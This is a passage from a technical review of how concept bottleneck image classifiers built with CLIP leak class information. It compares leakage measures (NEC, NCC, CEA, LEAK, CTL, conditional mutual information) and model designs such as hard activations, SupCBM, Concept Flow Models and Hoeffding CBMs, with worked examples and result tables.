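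De Santis and colleagues object to NEC because it restricts the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. Pineapples can be peeled or growing in a field, so one class may need many concepts even if each photograph needs few. Their replacement, the number of contributing concepts (NCC), counts concepts per image:

1. For each image and class, multiply every activation by its weight and drop the sign. These are the contributions.
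2. Add up the contributions from the largest down until they reach a share τ of the total, and record how many it took.
3. Average this number over all images and classes.

For example, contributions of 3.0, 1.5, 0.4, 0.08 and 0.02 add up to 5.0. With τ at 0.95, the sum must reach 4.75, so NCC counts the first three contributions, while NEC counts all five. With τ at 1, NCC equals NEC, provided no activation is exactly zero.

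Switching from NEC 5 to NCC 5 on ISIC2018, a dataset of skin lesions in seven classes, raised M-CBM's accuracy from 69.38% to 72.75% and the number of concepts it used from 29 to 47. But NCC limits leakage less strictly than NEC, because any number of concepts can share the remaining 5% of the contributions, and that 5% can decide between two classes with close scores. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that some leakage remains under NCC, since models trained on random words are still far more accurate than chance.

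Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, criticise NEC for a practical reason. It requires changes to training and extra tuning, while their measure works on a finished model. Concept-Efficient Accuracy (CEA) divides accuracy by a penalty for the number of concepts m:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β, with k = ⌈log₂ C⌉

The base k is the smallest number of yes-or-no signals that can distinguish C classes. For CUB's 200 species it is 8, because seven signals have only 128 combinations. Zhao and colleagues set β to 0.25, which makes the penalty grow slowly. Accuracy on CUB is divided by 1.19 for 64 concepts, 1.32 for 512 and 1.41 for 4,096. A model with 4,096 nonsense concepts and 70% accuracy would therefore get a CEA of 49.5%, slightly above the 48.8% of a model with 64 meaningful concepts and 58% accuracy.

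The reasoning behind k also assumes that each concept gives a yes-or-no answer. But the final layer of PS-CBM, the model proposed with CEA, receives soft scores, and a soft score can carry more information than a single yes-or-no answer. CEA measures how efficiently a model uses concepts, and leakage can make a model look more efficient than it is.

PS-CBM's training labels have the same weakness as VLG-CBM's. A concept gets the label 1 only if the image belongs to a class assigned to that concept and its CLIP similarity to the concept exceeds 0.20. PS-CBM merges concepts with nearly identical scores and shares them between classes, but it can also keep up to eight concepts per class that belong to no other class, so a label of 1 for any of these identifies the image's class.

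With CLIP's ResNet-50 backbone, PS-CBM was more accurate than a linear probe on all eleven datasets tested, for example 70.1% against 67.4% on CUB. If PS-CBM's projection layer is linear, it can represent only classifiers that a linear probe can also represent, so the gain must come from how it is trained. Possible causes include the class information in the concept labels and the sparsity penalty. Repeating the random-name test on PS-CBM would help to tell them apart.

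*AnyBottle* (2026) again limits the size of the whole concept list rather than the number of concepts per decision. It reports how many concepts its selection method keeps and plots accuracy as the list grows, which is more informative than accuracy at a single size. The same curve for random concepts would show at which sizes the selected concepts give higher accuracy.

All these measures count concepts without checking whether they are the right ones. Bénard and colleagues keep NEC and tested whether a low value steers a model towards relevant concepts. To the original lists they added irrelevant concepts whose scores mixed those of the original concepts with noise. They then trained sparse linear final layers and recorded what share of the selected concepts were these additions:

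| Dataset | NEC 5 | NEC 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 86% |
| xView | 59% | 57% |
| EuroSAT | 50% | 53% |
| RESISC-45 | 42% | 48% |
| CUB | 72% | 74% |
| ImageNet | 72% | 69% |

Halving the number of concepts barely changed the share of irrelevant ones, except on Waterbirds, where it fell but was still 78%. These shares depend on how many irrelevant concepts the researchers added, but the comparison between the two columns doesn't. Models using ordinary concept lists also relied on irrelevant concepts. On EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, a linear model at NEC 5 treated "streetlights and road signs" as evidence for "Sea & Lake". On CIFAR-10 at NEC 10, the positive concepts for "frog" included "horse's foot" and "ratline", a rope on a ship.

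*Clarity* (2026) proposes a measure that depends on both the number of selected concepts and whether they are correct. In one example from SUN, a dataset of scenes, one sparsity method selected 20 concepts, 10 of them correct, and another selected 54, 11 of them correct. The first method would look better by count alone, but the count wouldn't show that half of its concepts were wrong. Checking this required labels for the concepts in each image, which a label-free CBM doesn't have.

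## Changes to the model: binary activations, class hierarchies and non-linear final layers

Limiting the number of concepts doesn't change what each concept score contains or how the model combines the scores. Researchers have tried to change both by rounding each score to 0 or 1, spreading the concepts over a tree of classes, and replacing the linear final layer with non-linear curves. Each change reduces leakage in some tests, but none reliably stops a CLIP score from carrying class information unrelated to its concept's name. The tree model's resistance to random words comes mostly from having fewer concepts at each branching point.

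### Hard activations on artificial data

The clearest evidence for hard activations comes from *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, which uses artificial points instead of images. In its "Blobs" dataset, each point has two coordinates and belongs to one of four round clouds:

| Centre of the cloud | Concept | Class |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
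| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Each class has one cloud with the concept and one without it, so the concept's true value gives no information about the class. A small neural network learns to predict the concept. Its boundary runs between the two lower clouds and the two upper ones, so its soft score rises with a point's height. In order of increasing score, the clouds belong to classes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The score can therefore distinguish all four clouds, although the concept only divides them into two pairs.

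A second classifier then predicted each point's class from the three training points with the most similar scores. It was 85.6% accurate with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones. This kind of classifier can use any pattern in the scores, but a linear final layer can place only one cut-off on a single score, so it would classify at most three of the four clouds correctly.

Hard activations also discard useful information about uncertainty. In another dataset from the same work, all points of one class lie where the concept is impossible to determine, so an uncertain concept prediction helps identify the class. Accuracy was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with hard ones.

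The proposed remedy is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the concept network repeatedly with different neurons switched off at random, rounds each prediction to 0 or 1, and averages the results. This raised accuracy on the uncertain dataset to 95.2% but left it at 49.7% on Blobs, presumably because the runs give the same rounded predictions for points far from the boundary. Rounding before averaging is essential, since averaging the soft predictions gave 83.7% on Blobs. However, the average is still a real number, so it could leak information for points near the boundary. A direct-similarity model also has no trained concept network to run repeatedly.

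### Choosing a threshold for CLIP scores

The concept network in these experiments learned from true labels, so 0.5 was a natural threshold for its scores. CLIP similarities have no natural threshold. Bénard and colleagues report that they typically lie between 0.1 and 0.3 for a given concept and dataset. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 0.15, and 90% lay between 0.11 and 0.19. The threshold of 0.20 that PS-CBM uses to label its training images would set more than 95% of those scores to 0.

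A separate threshold for each concept, such as its average score on the training images, avoids this problem. But in a dataset without any teapots, the average would still mark roughly half of the images as containing one. Rescaling each concept's scores to run from 0 to 1, as Bénard and colleagues do to make them easier to read, causes a similar problem, because the image with the highest "teapot" score gets a 1 whatever it shows. Choosing a better threshold requires images in which people have marked the concept, and a label-free CBM has none.

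Even with a fixed threshold, many hard activations together can identify a class. In principle, eight yes-or-no signals are enough to distinguish CUB's 200 species. Signals from irrelevant words would be much noisier, but a model can compensate by using more of them.

In the earlier example, an irrelevant word's average scores differed by 0.006 between two classes, with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the threshold lies halfway between the averages, the hard activation matches the class 56% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of combining many such words, assuming that their scores vary independently:

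| Irrelevant words | Soft activations | Hard activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 93% | 88% |
| 400 | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Hard activations need about 1.6 times as many words to reach the same accuracy, so rounding at this threshold slows leakage without stopping it.

A high threshold is more effective. If the two averages are 0.182 and 0.176, a threshold of 0.25 sets the activation to 1 for about one image in 3,000 from the first class and one in 9,000 from the second, so the activation carries almost no information. But a high threshold would also erase concepts that are present but get low scores, as "legs" did in LF-CBM's filter for CIFAR-10.

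### A fixed table in place of the final layer

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, removed the trained final layer. In their model, SupCBM, a fixed table of zeros and ones records which concepts belong to each class, and a class's score is the sum of its own concepts' activations. They build the model in three steps:

1. GPT-4 lists five visible parts for each class, such as a beak or a tail, and six descriptions of each part's shape, colour or size. This two-level hierarchy gives 30 concepts per class.
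2. CLIP compares each training image with the 30 concepts of its true class. For each part, the two best-matching descriptions get the label 1, and every other concept in the model gets 0.
3. A single layer learns to predict these labels from the backbone's features. The training objective also rewards it for giving the correct class the highest score.

SupCBM was about as accurate as a classifier that uses the backbone features directly, with 85.98% against 86.41% on CUB and 70.11% against 70.10% on CIFAR-100. Despite the paper's title, only the training labels are binary. Each class score is a sum of probabilities between 0 and 1, so the finished model uses soft activations.

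Sun and colleagues argue that the table still prevents leakage, because two classes' scores can differ only through concepts that belong to one class and not the other. The scores do work this way, but that rules out leakage only if the activations measure the concepts they are named after. The training labels make this doubtful because, as in VLG-CBM, an image can get the label 1 only for concepts of its true class. The layer can therefore fit most of the labels by recognising the class.

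Nonsense phrases might therefore work almost as well as GPT-4's descriptions. If each phrase kept its place in the table, the labels would differ only in which two of the six phrases CLIP picked for each part. Sun and colleagues didn't test this.

They instead tested for leakage by removing concepts. They trained each model on the full concept list, ranked the concepts by importance, and removed the most important ones at prediction time. They took a faster fall in accuracy as a sign of less leakage, which is inconsistent with their statement that removing the top concepts should noticeably harm a model that leaks.

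The comparison included a linear model whose concepts were random. With the top 10% of its concepts removed, it still had about 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 90% on a dataset of 102 kinds of flower. SupCBM's accuracy fell fastest, followed by that of a version of SupCBM with a trained final layer, and then LaBo's.

The test mainly measures how widely a model spreads class information over its concepts. Random projections spread it widely, so the baseline loses accuracy slowly. But if all 30 concepts of each class were copies of a linear probe's score for that class, the model would leak completely and still misclassify an image once it lost the correct class's 30 concepts, which are 1% of a list of 3,000. Conversely, a model that faithfully detected many relevant features could lose several and still be accurate. SupCBM's rapid loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it leaks less.

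### Concept Flow Models

Wang and Paschke's Concept Flow Model divides one large classification into a hierarchy of smaller ones. An image might first go to "animal" rather than "vehicle", then to "domesticated animal", and then to "cat". Each decision uses its own short list of concepts.

To build the tree, Wang and Paschke average the CLIP image embeddings of each class and repeatedly merge the closest groups of classes. They then prune internal nodes (branching points) where the groups are too similar. Their main experiments use trees with four internal nodes.

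Each node's candidate concepts come from the classes below it. A sparse linear classifier selects the candidates whose CLIP similarities best predict the class. If s_v holds an image's similarities to the concepts at node v, the probabilities of the node's branches are

softmax(s_v W_v / T_v),

where W_v holds the node's trained weights and T_v is a trained number that makes the probabilities more or less extreme. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The score of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path from the root, multiplied by a trained correction for that class.

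For one misclassified photograph, the probabilities along the chosen path were 100%, 69.24% and 99.21%, which multiply to 68.7%. A user can see that the second decision was the uncertain one.

The tree keeps some irrelevant concepts out of a decision. For a photograph of a cat, a flat model used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors", which the Concept Flow Model had assigned to its vehicle branch. The separation is incomplete because every image passes through the root and its concepts. The tree also does not ensure that the concepts on the chosen path are visible in the image. In a correctly classified photograph of a weightlifter doing a clean and jerk, the top concepts included "child-sized cleaning tool", perhaps because of the word "clean".

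Wang and Paschke argue that a tree needs more random concepts than a flat model because each of its m internal nodes needs its own set. They argue that the size of each set must be proportional to the number of features d, so the whole tree needs a number proportional to md. For their CLIP backbone and four nodes, md is 4 × 512 = 2,048.

They explain this result but give no proof. The claim that every node needs so many concepts is too strong, because far fewer can separate classes that lie far apart. With 512 random phrases in total, a quarter of md, the tree reached 90.39% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

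### Whether the tree or the shorter lists reduce leakage

The Concept Flow Model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.46% with 60 random phrases and 91.59% with 60 sensible concepts, a much wider gap than the flat model's. Wang and Paschke report an NEC of 6.9 for the tree, compared with about 57 for the flat models.

The figure of 6.9 is hard to reconcile with 60 concepts. Every internal node has at least two of the ten classes below it, so each concept is on the path of at least a fifth of the classes. Counting every concept on a class's path would therefore give an average of at least 12 concepts per class. Wang and Paschke don't explain how they count, so the comparison with 57 is uncertain.

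A better test of the tree compares it with a flat model that has as many random phrases as each node. The tree then has four times as many phrases in total:

| Random phrases per node or flat layer | Tree with four nodes | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.76% | 56.14% |
| 16 | 75.95% | 76.86% |
| 32 | 86.30% | 85.49% |
| 64 | 88.94% | 89.68% |
| 128 | 90.39% | 91.04% |

The two models are about equally accurate, so the tree lowers accuracy with random phrases mainly by giving each node fewer of them. This is consistent with the results for different numbers of nodes, where accuracy with 60 random phrases in total fell from 88.41% with one node to 54.05% with nine.

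The branching itself removes almost no class information. When Wang and Paschke left out the concepts and gave each node the full image embedding, the tree reached 94.67% accuracy, compared with 94.75% for a linear probe. How the tree groups the classes also matters little on CIFAR-10, where a randomly built tree with sensible concepts reached 90.82% and the usual tree reached 92.26% in the same experiment. The grouping matters more on CUB, where the random tree was about five points less accurate than the usual one.

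Sensible concepts kept the tree accurate with only about 15 concepts per node, so their advantage needs a separate explanation. Much of it may come from how Wang and Paschke chose the concepts. When they picked sensible concepts at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.25%, about five points higher than with random phrases. Selecting concepts by how well they predict the class added another eleven points. These figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest selection contributed more than the meaning of the words. Applying the same selection to thousands of random phrases would test this directly.

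A sparsity penalty on a flat model also makes random phrases less useful. With a strong penalty, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 37.29% with 60 random phrases, while Post-hoc CBM's sensible concepts gave 85.85% at an NEC of 5. The penalty strength was the same in both cases, but the mixture of penalty terms differed slightly. The gap of almost 49 points is much larger than the tree's 15-point gap. The tree's advantage is its higher accuracy with sensible concepts, 90.66% at the same reported NEC. However, the two models chose their concepts by different methods, and Wang and Paschke didn't test random phrases in the tree at that NEC.

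The tree is less resistant to leakage on ImageNet. With 1,000 concepts and five internal nodes, its accuracy was 69.61% with random phrases and 72.88% with sensible concepts. About 200 phrases per node were enough to bring the model with random phrases within 3.3 points of the one with sensible concepts.

### Curves in place of linear weights

Tapli and colleagues put a non-linear function before the concept activations, whereas Bénard and colleagues put one after them. Their Hoeffding CBM uses CLIP similarities as activations and gives each selected concept a curve instead of a single weight. A class score is

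a constant + f₁(g₁) + f₂(g₂) + …,

where g_j is the score of concept j, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and f_j is its curve for that class.

Bénard and colleagues argue that linear final layers select irrelevant concepts to compensate for their own lack of flexibility. In their example, the correct class score is 0 while g₁ is below 0.5 and then rises as 10(g₁ − 0.5). A second concept score, g₂, is 1 − 2g₁ below 0.5 and 0 above it. It has no effect of its own on the class, but apart from a little noise, the correct score equals

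10g₁ − 5 + 5g₂.

A linear layer can therefore use g₂ to produce the bend at 0.5. Adding g₂ raised the linear model's explained variance from 80% to 94%. The Hoeffding method explained 99% by fitting a curve to g₁, with almost no contribution from g₂.

To fit the curves, Bénard and colleagues first train XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, to recognise each class from the concept scores. They then use the Hoeffding decomposition to break its output into a separate curve for each concept. The decomposition attributes an effect to several concepts jointly only if effects of fewer concepts can't account for it. They keep the curves that vary most, choosing how many by the desired NEC, and retrain the model on their concepts.

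Bénard and colleagues prove that an irrelevant concept gets a curve of zero in the exact decomposition, where a concept is irrelevant if its score adds no information about the class once the model has the relevant scores. This definition is statistical and ignores what the concept's name means. If the score for "teapot" helps to tell cats from dogs in a way that no other score does, "teapot" counts as relevant. The theorem therefore covers inter-concept leakage but not the leakage of class information that is missing from the other scores, which they acknowledge can remain.

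The theorem also requires that no concept score be an exact function of the others. This condition fails when there are more concepts than CLIP features. The version of CLIP they used has 768 features, and their concept lists for ImageNet and RESISC-45, a dataset of satellite images, are longer than that.

### Deliberately leaky copies

Bénard and colleagues also included the Hoeffding CBM in their test with added irrelevant concepts. They added a leaky copy of each original concept, made by capping the original's CLIP scores at the 80th percentile and adding random noise. The copies carried information about the original concepts but nothing new about the class. Since they made up half of the list, a random choice would select them 50% of the time.

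The next table gives the share of selected concepts that were leaky copies at an NEC of 5, followed by accuracy on the original lists without copies. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is another method that fits a curve for each concept.

| Dataset | Copies, linear | Copies, EBM | Copies, Hoeffding | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78% | 40% | 0% | 57.5% | 67.7% |
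| xView | 59% | 3.2% | 0% | 90.6% | 94.2% |
| EuroSAT | 50% | 1.2% | 0% | 83.0% | 86.4% |
| RESISC-45 | 42% | 64% | 3.5% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| CUB | 72% | 65% | 24% | 44.1% | 40.4% |
| ImageNet | 72% | not run | 3.8% | 41.2% | 60.5% |

The Hoeffding CBM selected the fewest copies on every dataset. EBM's results show that curves alone don't guarantee few copies, although Bénard and colleagues had to shorten its training on RESISC-45 and CUB. At an NEC of 10, the Hoeffding CBM's share of copies rose to 15% on ImageNet and 33% on CUB. The Hoeffding CBM was also less accurate than the linear model on CUB. Bénard and colleagues attribute this to the dataset having only 30 training images per species.

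The way the copies were made puts the linear model at a disadvantage. Apart from the noise, an original score minus its copy is 0 for four-fifths of the images and positive for the rest. A linear layer can use this difference to build a bend, as it did with g₂ in the example. A model with curves can do this without the copy.

Bénard and colleagues also tried copies based on squared scores. With these, the share of copies at an NEC of 5 ranged from 12% to 78% for the linear model and from 0% to 20% for the Hoeffding CBM. On Waterbirds at an NEC of 10, the two were nearly equal, at 17% and 14%. The advantage holds for this kind of copy too, but its size depends heavily on the kind of copy and the dataset.

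Inspecting models trained on ordinary lists gives more direct evidence about irrelevant names. On CIFAR-10 at an NEC of 10, Bénard and colleagues found that the linear model used 13 clearly irrelevant concepts as evidence for a class, while the Hoeffding CBM used five. It still used "gymnastic apparatus" as evidence for trucks. On EuroSAT, it used "recreational activities (swimming, boating)" as evidence for forests, perhaps because CLIP associates their blue-green colour with water.

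Curves could even increase leakage from a single concept. In the Blobs dataset, the classes alternate as the concept score rises, so one linear cut-off classifies at most three of the four clouds correctly, while a curve that rises, falls and rises again could classify all four. The Hoeffding CBM forces a curve to be monotone (only rising or only falling) if at least 80% of its total change is in one direction. Curves that change direction more evenly are not constrained this way, so they could still fit an alternating pattern. Testing the model with random words would show how much this matters, but Bénard and colleagues' leakage tests all use copies of sensible concepts.

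### Penalties on excess information

Where human concept labels exist, training can penalise leakage directly. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) adds a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j), the information that activation Z_j carries about the image X beyond the concept's true label C_j. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the activation towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. A woodpecker and a finch that both have red heads should then get nearly the same activation for "a red head", so the activation can encode little about the species.

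Without human labels, the penalty needs a substitute for C_j. Using the CLIP similarity itself would leave all the information in that similarity unpenalized, including the small differences between cats and dogs in the score for "teapot". Rounding the similarity first would make the result depend on the threshold. LF-CBM, VLG-CBM, the Concept Flow Model and the Hoeffding CBM don't use such a penalty, so their results can't show whether it would work on CLIP-scored concepts.

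## Measuring leakage with and without labelled concepts

An activation can predict the class well without leaking, since even a faithful score for "a red head" would help identify woodpeckers. Measuring leakage directly therefore requires true concept values, which a label-free CBM lacks.

Researchers work around this by testing label-free methods on datasets that people have already annotated. They train the model on CLIP's scores as usual and use the human labels only for evaluation. But the concept list can then contain only concepts with human labels, so the tested model differs from the one its designers would build.

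### LEAK, step by step

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) used three annotated datasets. Shapes3d contains computer-generated pictures of simple objects, with 42 concepts such as "red wall", and the model decides whether a picture shows a red pill. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "eyeglasses", and the model predicts the person's gender. CUB has 112 concepts and 200 species.

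Debole and colleagues tested LF-CBM, LaBo and VLG-CBM. For comparison, they trained a standard CBM on the human labels and a model called Naïve on yes-or-no answers from the vision-language model LLaVA. Every model used the dataset's own attributes as its concept list. To keep the lists identical, they switched off LF-CBM's filters for absent and poorly matched concepts.

Their leakage score, LEAK, compares how well the activations and the true values predict the class, starting with the concepts that should be least useful:

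1. Sort the k concepts by the correlation between their true values and the class, from weakest to strongest.
2. Train one linear classifier to predict the class from the true values of the first ℓ concepts, and another to predict it from the model's activations for the same concepts.
3. Subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's. F1 is a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. Call the difference gap_ℓ.
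4. Repeat this for every ℓ from 1 to k, count negative gaps as 0, and average the gaps.
5. Divide the average by Z, which is 1 minus the mean F1 score of the true values. This makes the highest possible score 1.

In symbols, LEAK = (1/kZ) Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0). Here is an invented example with four concepts:

| Concepts used | F1 from true values | F1 from activations | Gap, with negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
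| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0 |

The average gap is 0.1125. The true values have a mean F1 of 0.60, so Z is 0.40 and LEAK is 0.1125 / 0.40 = 0.28. With all four concepts, the activations predict the class slightly worse than the true values do. The leakage appears only in the first three rows, where the true values carry little information about the class.

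The journal version, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), adds a check on simulated data with 16 concepts, four of which determine the class. Random activations had a LEAK of 0.02, and true concept values with added noise had 0.001. When every activation was a noisy copy of the class label, LEAK rose from 0.58 to 0.96 as the noise decreased. Activations that mixed the 16 true concepts gave 0.58 to 0.60, because the activations for the 12 irrelevant concepts then carried some information about the four relevant ones.

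### LEAK and concept accuracy for LF-CBM and similar models

The results are averages over five runs. Higher is better for class F1 and concept AUC, and lower is better for LEAK.

| Dataset | Model | Class F1 | Concept AUC | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d | CBM with human labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
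| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| CelebA | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| CUB | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 |
| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

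The AUC column is safer to read as a ranking of the models than as a measure of how often each one is right. AUC normally means the probability that a random image with the concept scores higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. LF-CBM's 0.31 would mean that it usually scores the image without the concept higher. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing scores the share of images that have the concept, or about 0.1 for one of ten wall colours. Debole and colleagues describe the measure as ordinary AUC and don't discuss the values below 0.5.

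Shapes3d gives the clearest evidence of leakage. LF-CBM recognised the red pill almost as well as the CBM with human labels, although its concept activations were far less accurate and its LEAK was 0.64. CLIP itself was inaccurate on these pictures, with a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30 even after Debole and colleagues used some true labels to turn its scores into yes-or-no answers.

VLG-CBM has the lowest LEAK on Shapes3d because it predicts classes poorly, not because it prevents leakage. Its class F1 was only 0.52, so its activations contained little information about the class from any source. Debole and colleagues warn that inaccurate class predictions naturally lower the score.

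On CelebA, every model's activations predicted gender better than the true concept values did, even with all 39 concepts, so the activations must have contained information that none of the annotated concepts supply. The CBM trained on human labels had a LEAK of 0.41, nearly the same as LaBo's, so scoring concepts with CLIP doesn't always produce more leakage than training on human labels.

The scores on CUB are the hardest to interpret. LF-CBM's LEAK of 0.01 suggests little leakage, while the CBM with far more accurate concepts gets 0.10. Yet the two models have almost the same class F1. If LF-CBM's activations measure the named attributes badly and still identify the species this well, much of their information probably comes from something other than those attributes.

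LEAK doesn't detect this because CUB's true concepts are so informative. The 112 concepts match Koh and colleagues' version of the dataset, which gives every bird of a species the same attributes. Saralajew and colleagues instead used image-by-image annotations, which gave only 37.5% accuracy. When the true values nearly determine the species, no set of activations can predict it much better, so the gaps stay at or below zero regardless of how information enters the activations.

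The shorter concept lists may also have reduced leakage. Debole and colleagues count 370 concepts in LF-CBM's original CUB model, and LaBo's had at least 2,000. They suggest that longer lists let a model retain more information about the class, so the published models could leak more than their 112-concept versions.

LEAK also doesn't measure whether the model uses the leaked information. By its formula, LEAK can't exceed the highest F1 score that the activations reach in the test. LaBo's LEAK on Shapes3d is 0.81, but its class F1 is 0.76, so the classifiers trained for the test must have extracted more information from the activations than LaBo's own final layer did.

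Across all 75 trained models, class F1 and LEAK had a rank correlation of 0.64, and on CUB it was 0.97. Debole and colleagues take this as a sign that leaked information improves class predictions. But some correlation is built into the score. The F1 scores for the true concept values are fixed for each dataset, so LEAK tends to rise whenever the activations become more predictive of the class.

### Concepts-task leakage and interconcept leakage

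*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* uses mutual information instead of F1 scores, which turns the earlier definitions of task leakage and inter-concept leakage into scores. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) compares what the activation ĉ_i and the true value c_i reveal about the class y:

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

H(y), the entropy of the class, measures how uncertain the class is before anyone looks at the concepts. Dividing by H(y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with two cats and two dogs, "teapot" has a CTL of 1.

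Interconcept leakage (ICL) makes the same comparison for a pair of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i)H(c_j)))

If red heads and black wings occur independently in the dataset but their activations rise and fall together, the ICL of the pair is positive. A model's overall CTL is the average over concepts, and its overall ICL is the average over pairs. Both use an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points.

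The tests used synthetic data and models trained on true concept labels. Two models recognised every concept and class correctly, so accuracy did not distinguish them. But when their final layers received the true concept values instead of the activations, one model's accuracy stayed the same and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. CTL and ICL were both clearly higher for the model whose accuracy fell. Across six versions of the datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.84.

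Two causes of leakage found in the same tests also apply to label-free models. Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine settings, and using a linear final layer for a nonlinear task increased it in seven of nine.

The tests also cast doubt on the oracle impurity score (OIS), an older measure of how well each activation predicts the other concepts. OIS was well above zero even for hard CBMs, and repeated measurements of the same model varied widely. Debole and colleagues had used a version of OIS and found values of 0.15 to 0.17 for LF-CBM, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 for the CBM with human labels. This suggests that LF-CBM mixes concepts more, but the bias in OIS makes it uncertain how much more.

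CTL examines one concept at a time, so it doesn't capture how leakage adds up across a long list of irrelevant words. In the earlier example, the model classified 56% of images correctly with one irrelevant word and 93% with a hundred. Each word carries only about 0.016 bits of information about the class, so the average CTL is about 0.016 bits in both cases. A model can therefore have a low CTL and still classify accurately using meaningless concepts.

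### The conditional measure and its negative estimates

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what all the activations together add for someone who already knows all the true concept values:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

The first term is the uncertainty about the class given the true values, and the second is the uncertainty given both the true values and the activations. To estimate them, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on c and another on both c and ĉ. For each classifier, they then average −log p over test images, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class.

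Suppose the first classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on each of two test images, so its average is 1 bit. If the second classifier gives 0.8 on both, its average is 0.32 bits, and the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.68 bits.

True leakage can't be negative under this definition, since extra information never increases uncertainty on average. The estimate can still be negative if the classifier with more inputs overfits. For example, if the second classifier assigns the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one example and 0.1 on another, its average log loss is 1.74 bits and the estimate is −0.74 bits.

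Makonnen and colleagues saw such negative values in their own tests on artificial data with five classes and 50 or 200 concepts, where they controlled how much extra information leaked into the activations. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell. XGBoost gave the most stable estimates, which were rarely negative. Random forests, which average many decision trees, often gave negative values, and their estimates sometimes barely changed with the amount of leakage. Negative values occurred in the tests with 500 input features but not in those with 2,500.

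### Where the measures disagree

LEAK and CTL both subtract one total from another, so information that is missing from an activation can cancel out information that shouldn't be there. Suppose a dataset has four equally common kinds of bird, one for each combination of head colour (red or brown) and habitat (water or land). The model's only concept is "a red head", but its activation detects water. The true value and the activation each supply one bit about the kind of bird, so LEAK and CTL are both 0. The conditional measure gives 1 bit, because someone who already knows the head colour still learns from the activation whether the bird lives on water.

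The next table compares this case with the hundred irrelevant words and with Debole and colleagues' simulated activations that mix the true concepts. The values for the first two cases follow from the definitions, with ordinary accuracy in place of F1.

| Case | LEAK | Average CTL | Conditional measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A red head" detects water instead | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 100 irrelevant words | about 0.65 | 0.016 | about 0.76 bits |
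| Activations mix the true concepts | 0.58 to 0.60 | above 0 | 0 |

The last row shows a problem that the conditional measure does not detect. The mixed activations contain only information about the true concept values, so they add nothing for someone who already knows all of those values. But a single activation would still mislead a user who reads it as the one concept it is named after.

Debole and colleagues used two of these measures, LEAK and OIS, to test LF-CBM and LaBo on concepts that CLIP scored. The experiments for CTL and ICL used models trained on true labels, and Makonnen and colleagues used only synthetic data.

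Applying these measures to CLIP scores would raise practical problems. The usual form of entropy for a continuous score depends on the score's units. A normally distributed similarity with a standard deviation of 0.02 has an entropy of −3.6 bits, and multiplying every score by 1,000 raises this to 6.4 bits without adding any information. ICL divides by such entropies, so its value for CLIP scores could depend on how the researcher scales them. The conditional measure needs reliable probabilities for every class, which may be hard to get on CUB, where Debole and colleagues had about 24 training images for each of 200 species.

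### A synthetic benchmark with CLIP-labelled concepts

Synthetic images offer another way to get true concept values, since the program that draws an image determines what it contains. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, generated pictures of robots of two types. A known rule determines the type from body features such as head and foot shape. They had CLIP label 12 concepts in these pictures and trained the label-free CBM of Oikarinen and colleagues on the result.

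The model was 71.9% accurate. Skirzyński and colleagues then replaced some of its concept activations with their true values, which should help a model that relies on its concepts. Accuracy instead fell by an average of 14.7 points across three settings, which allowed changes to up to one, up to three, or all uncertain concepts.

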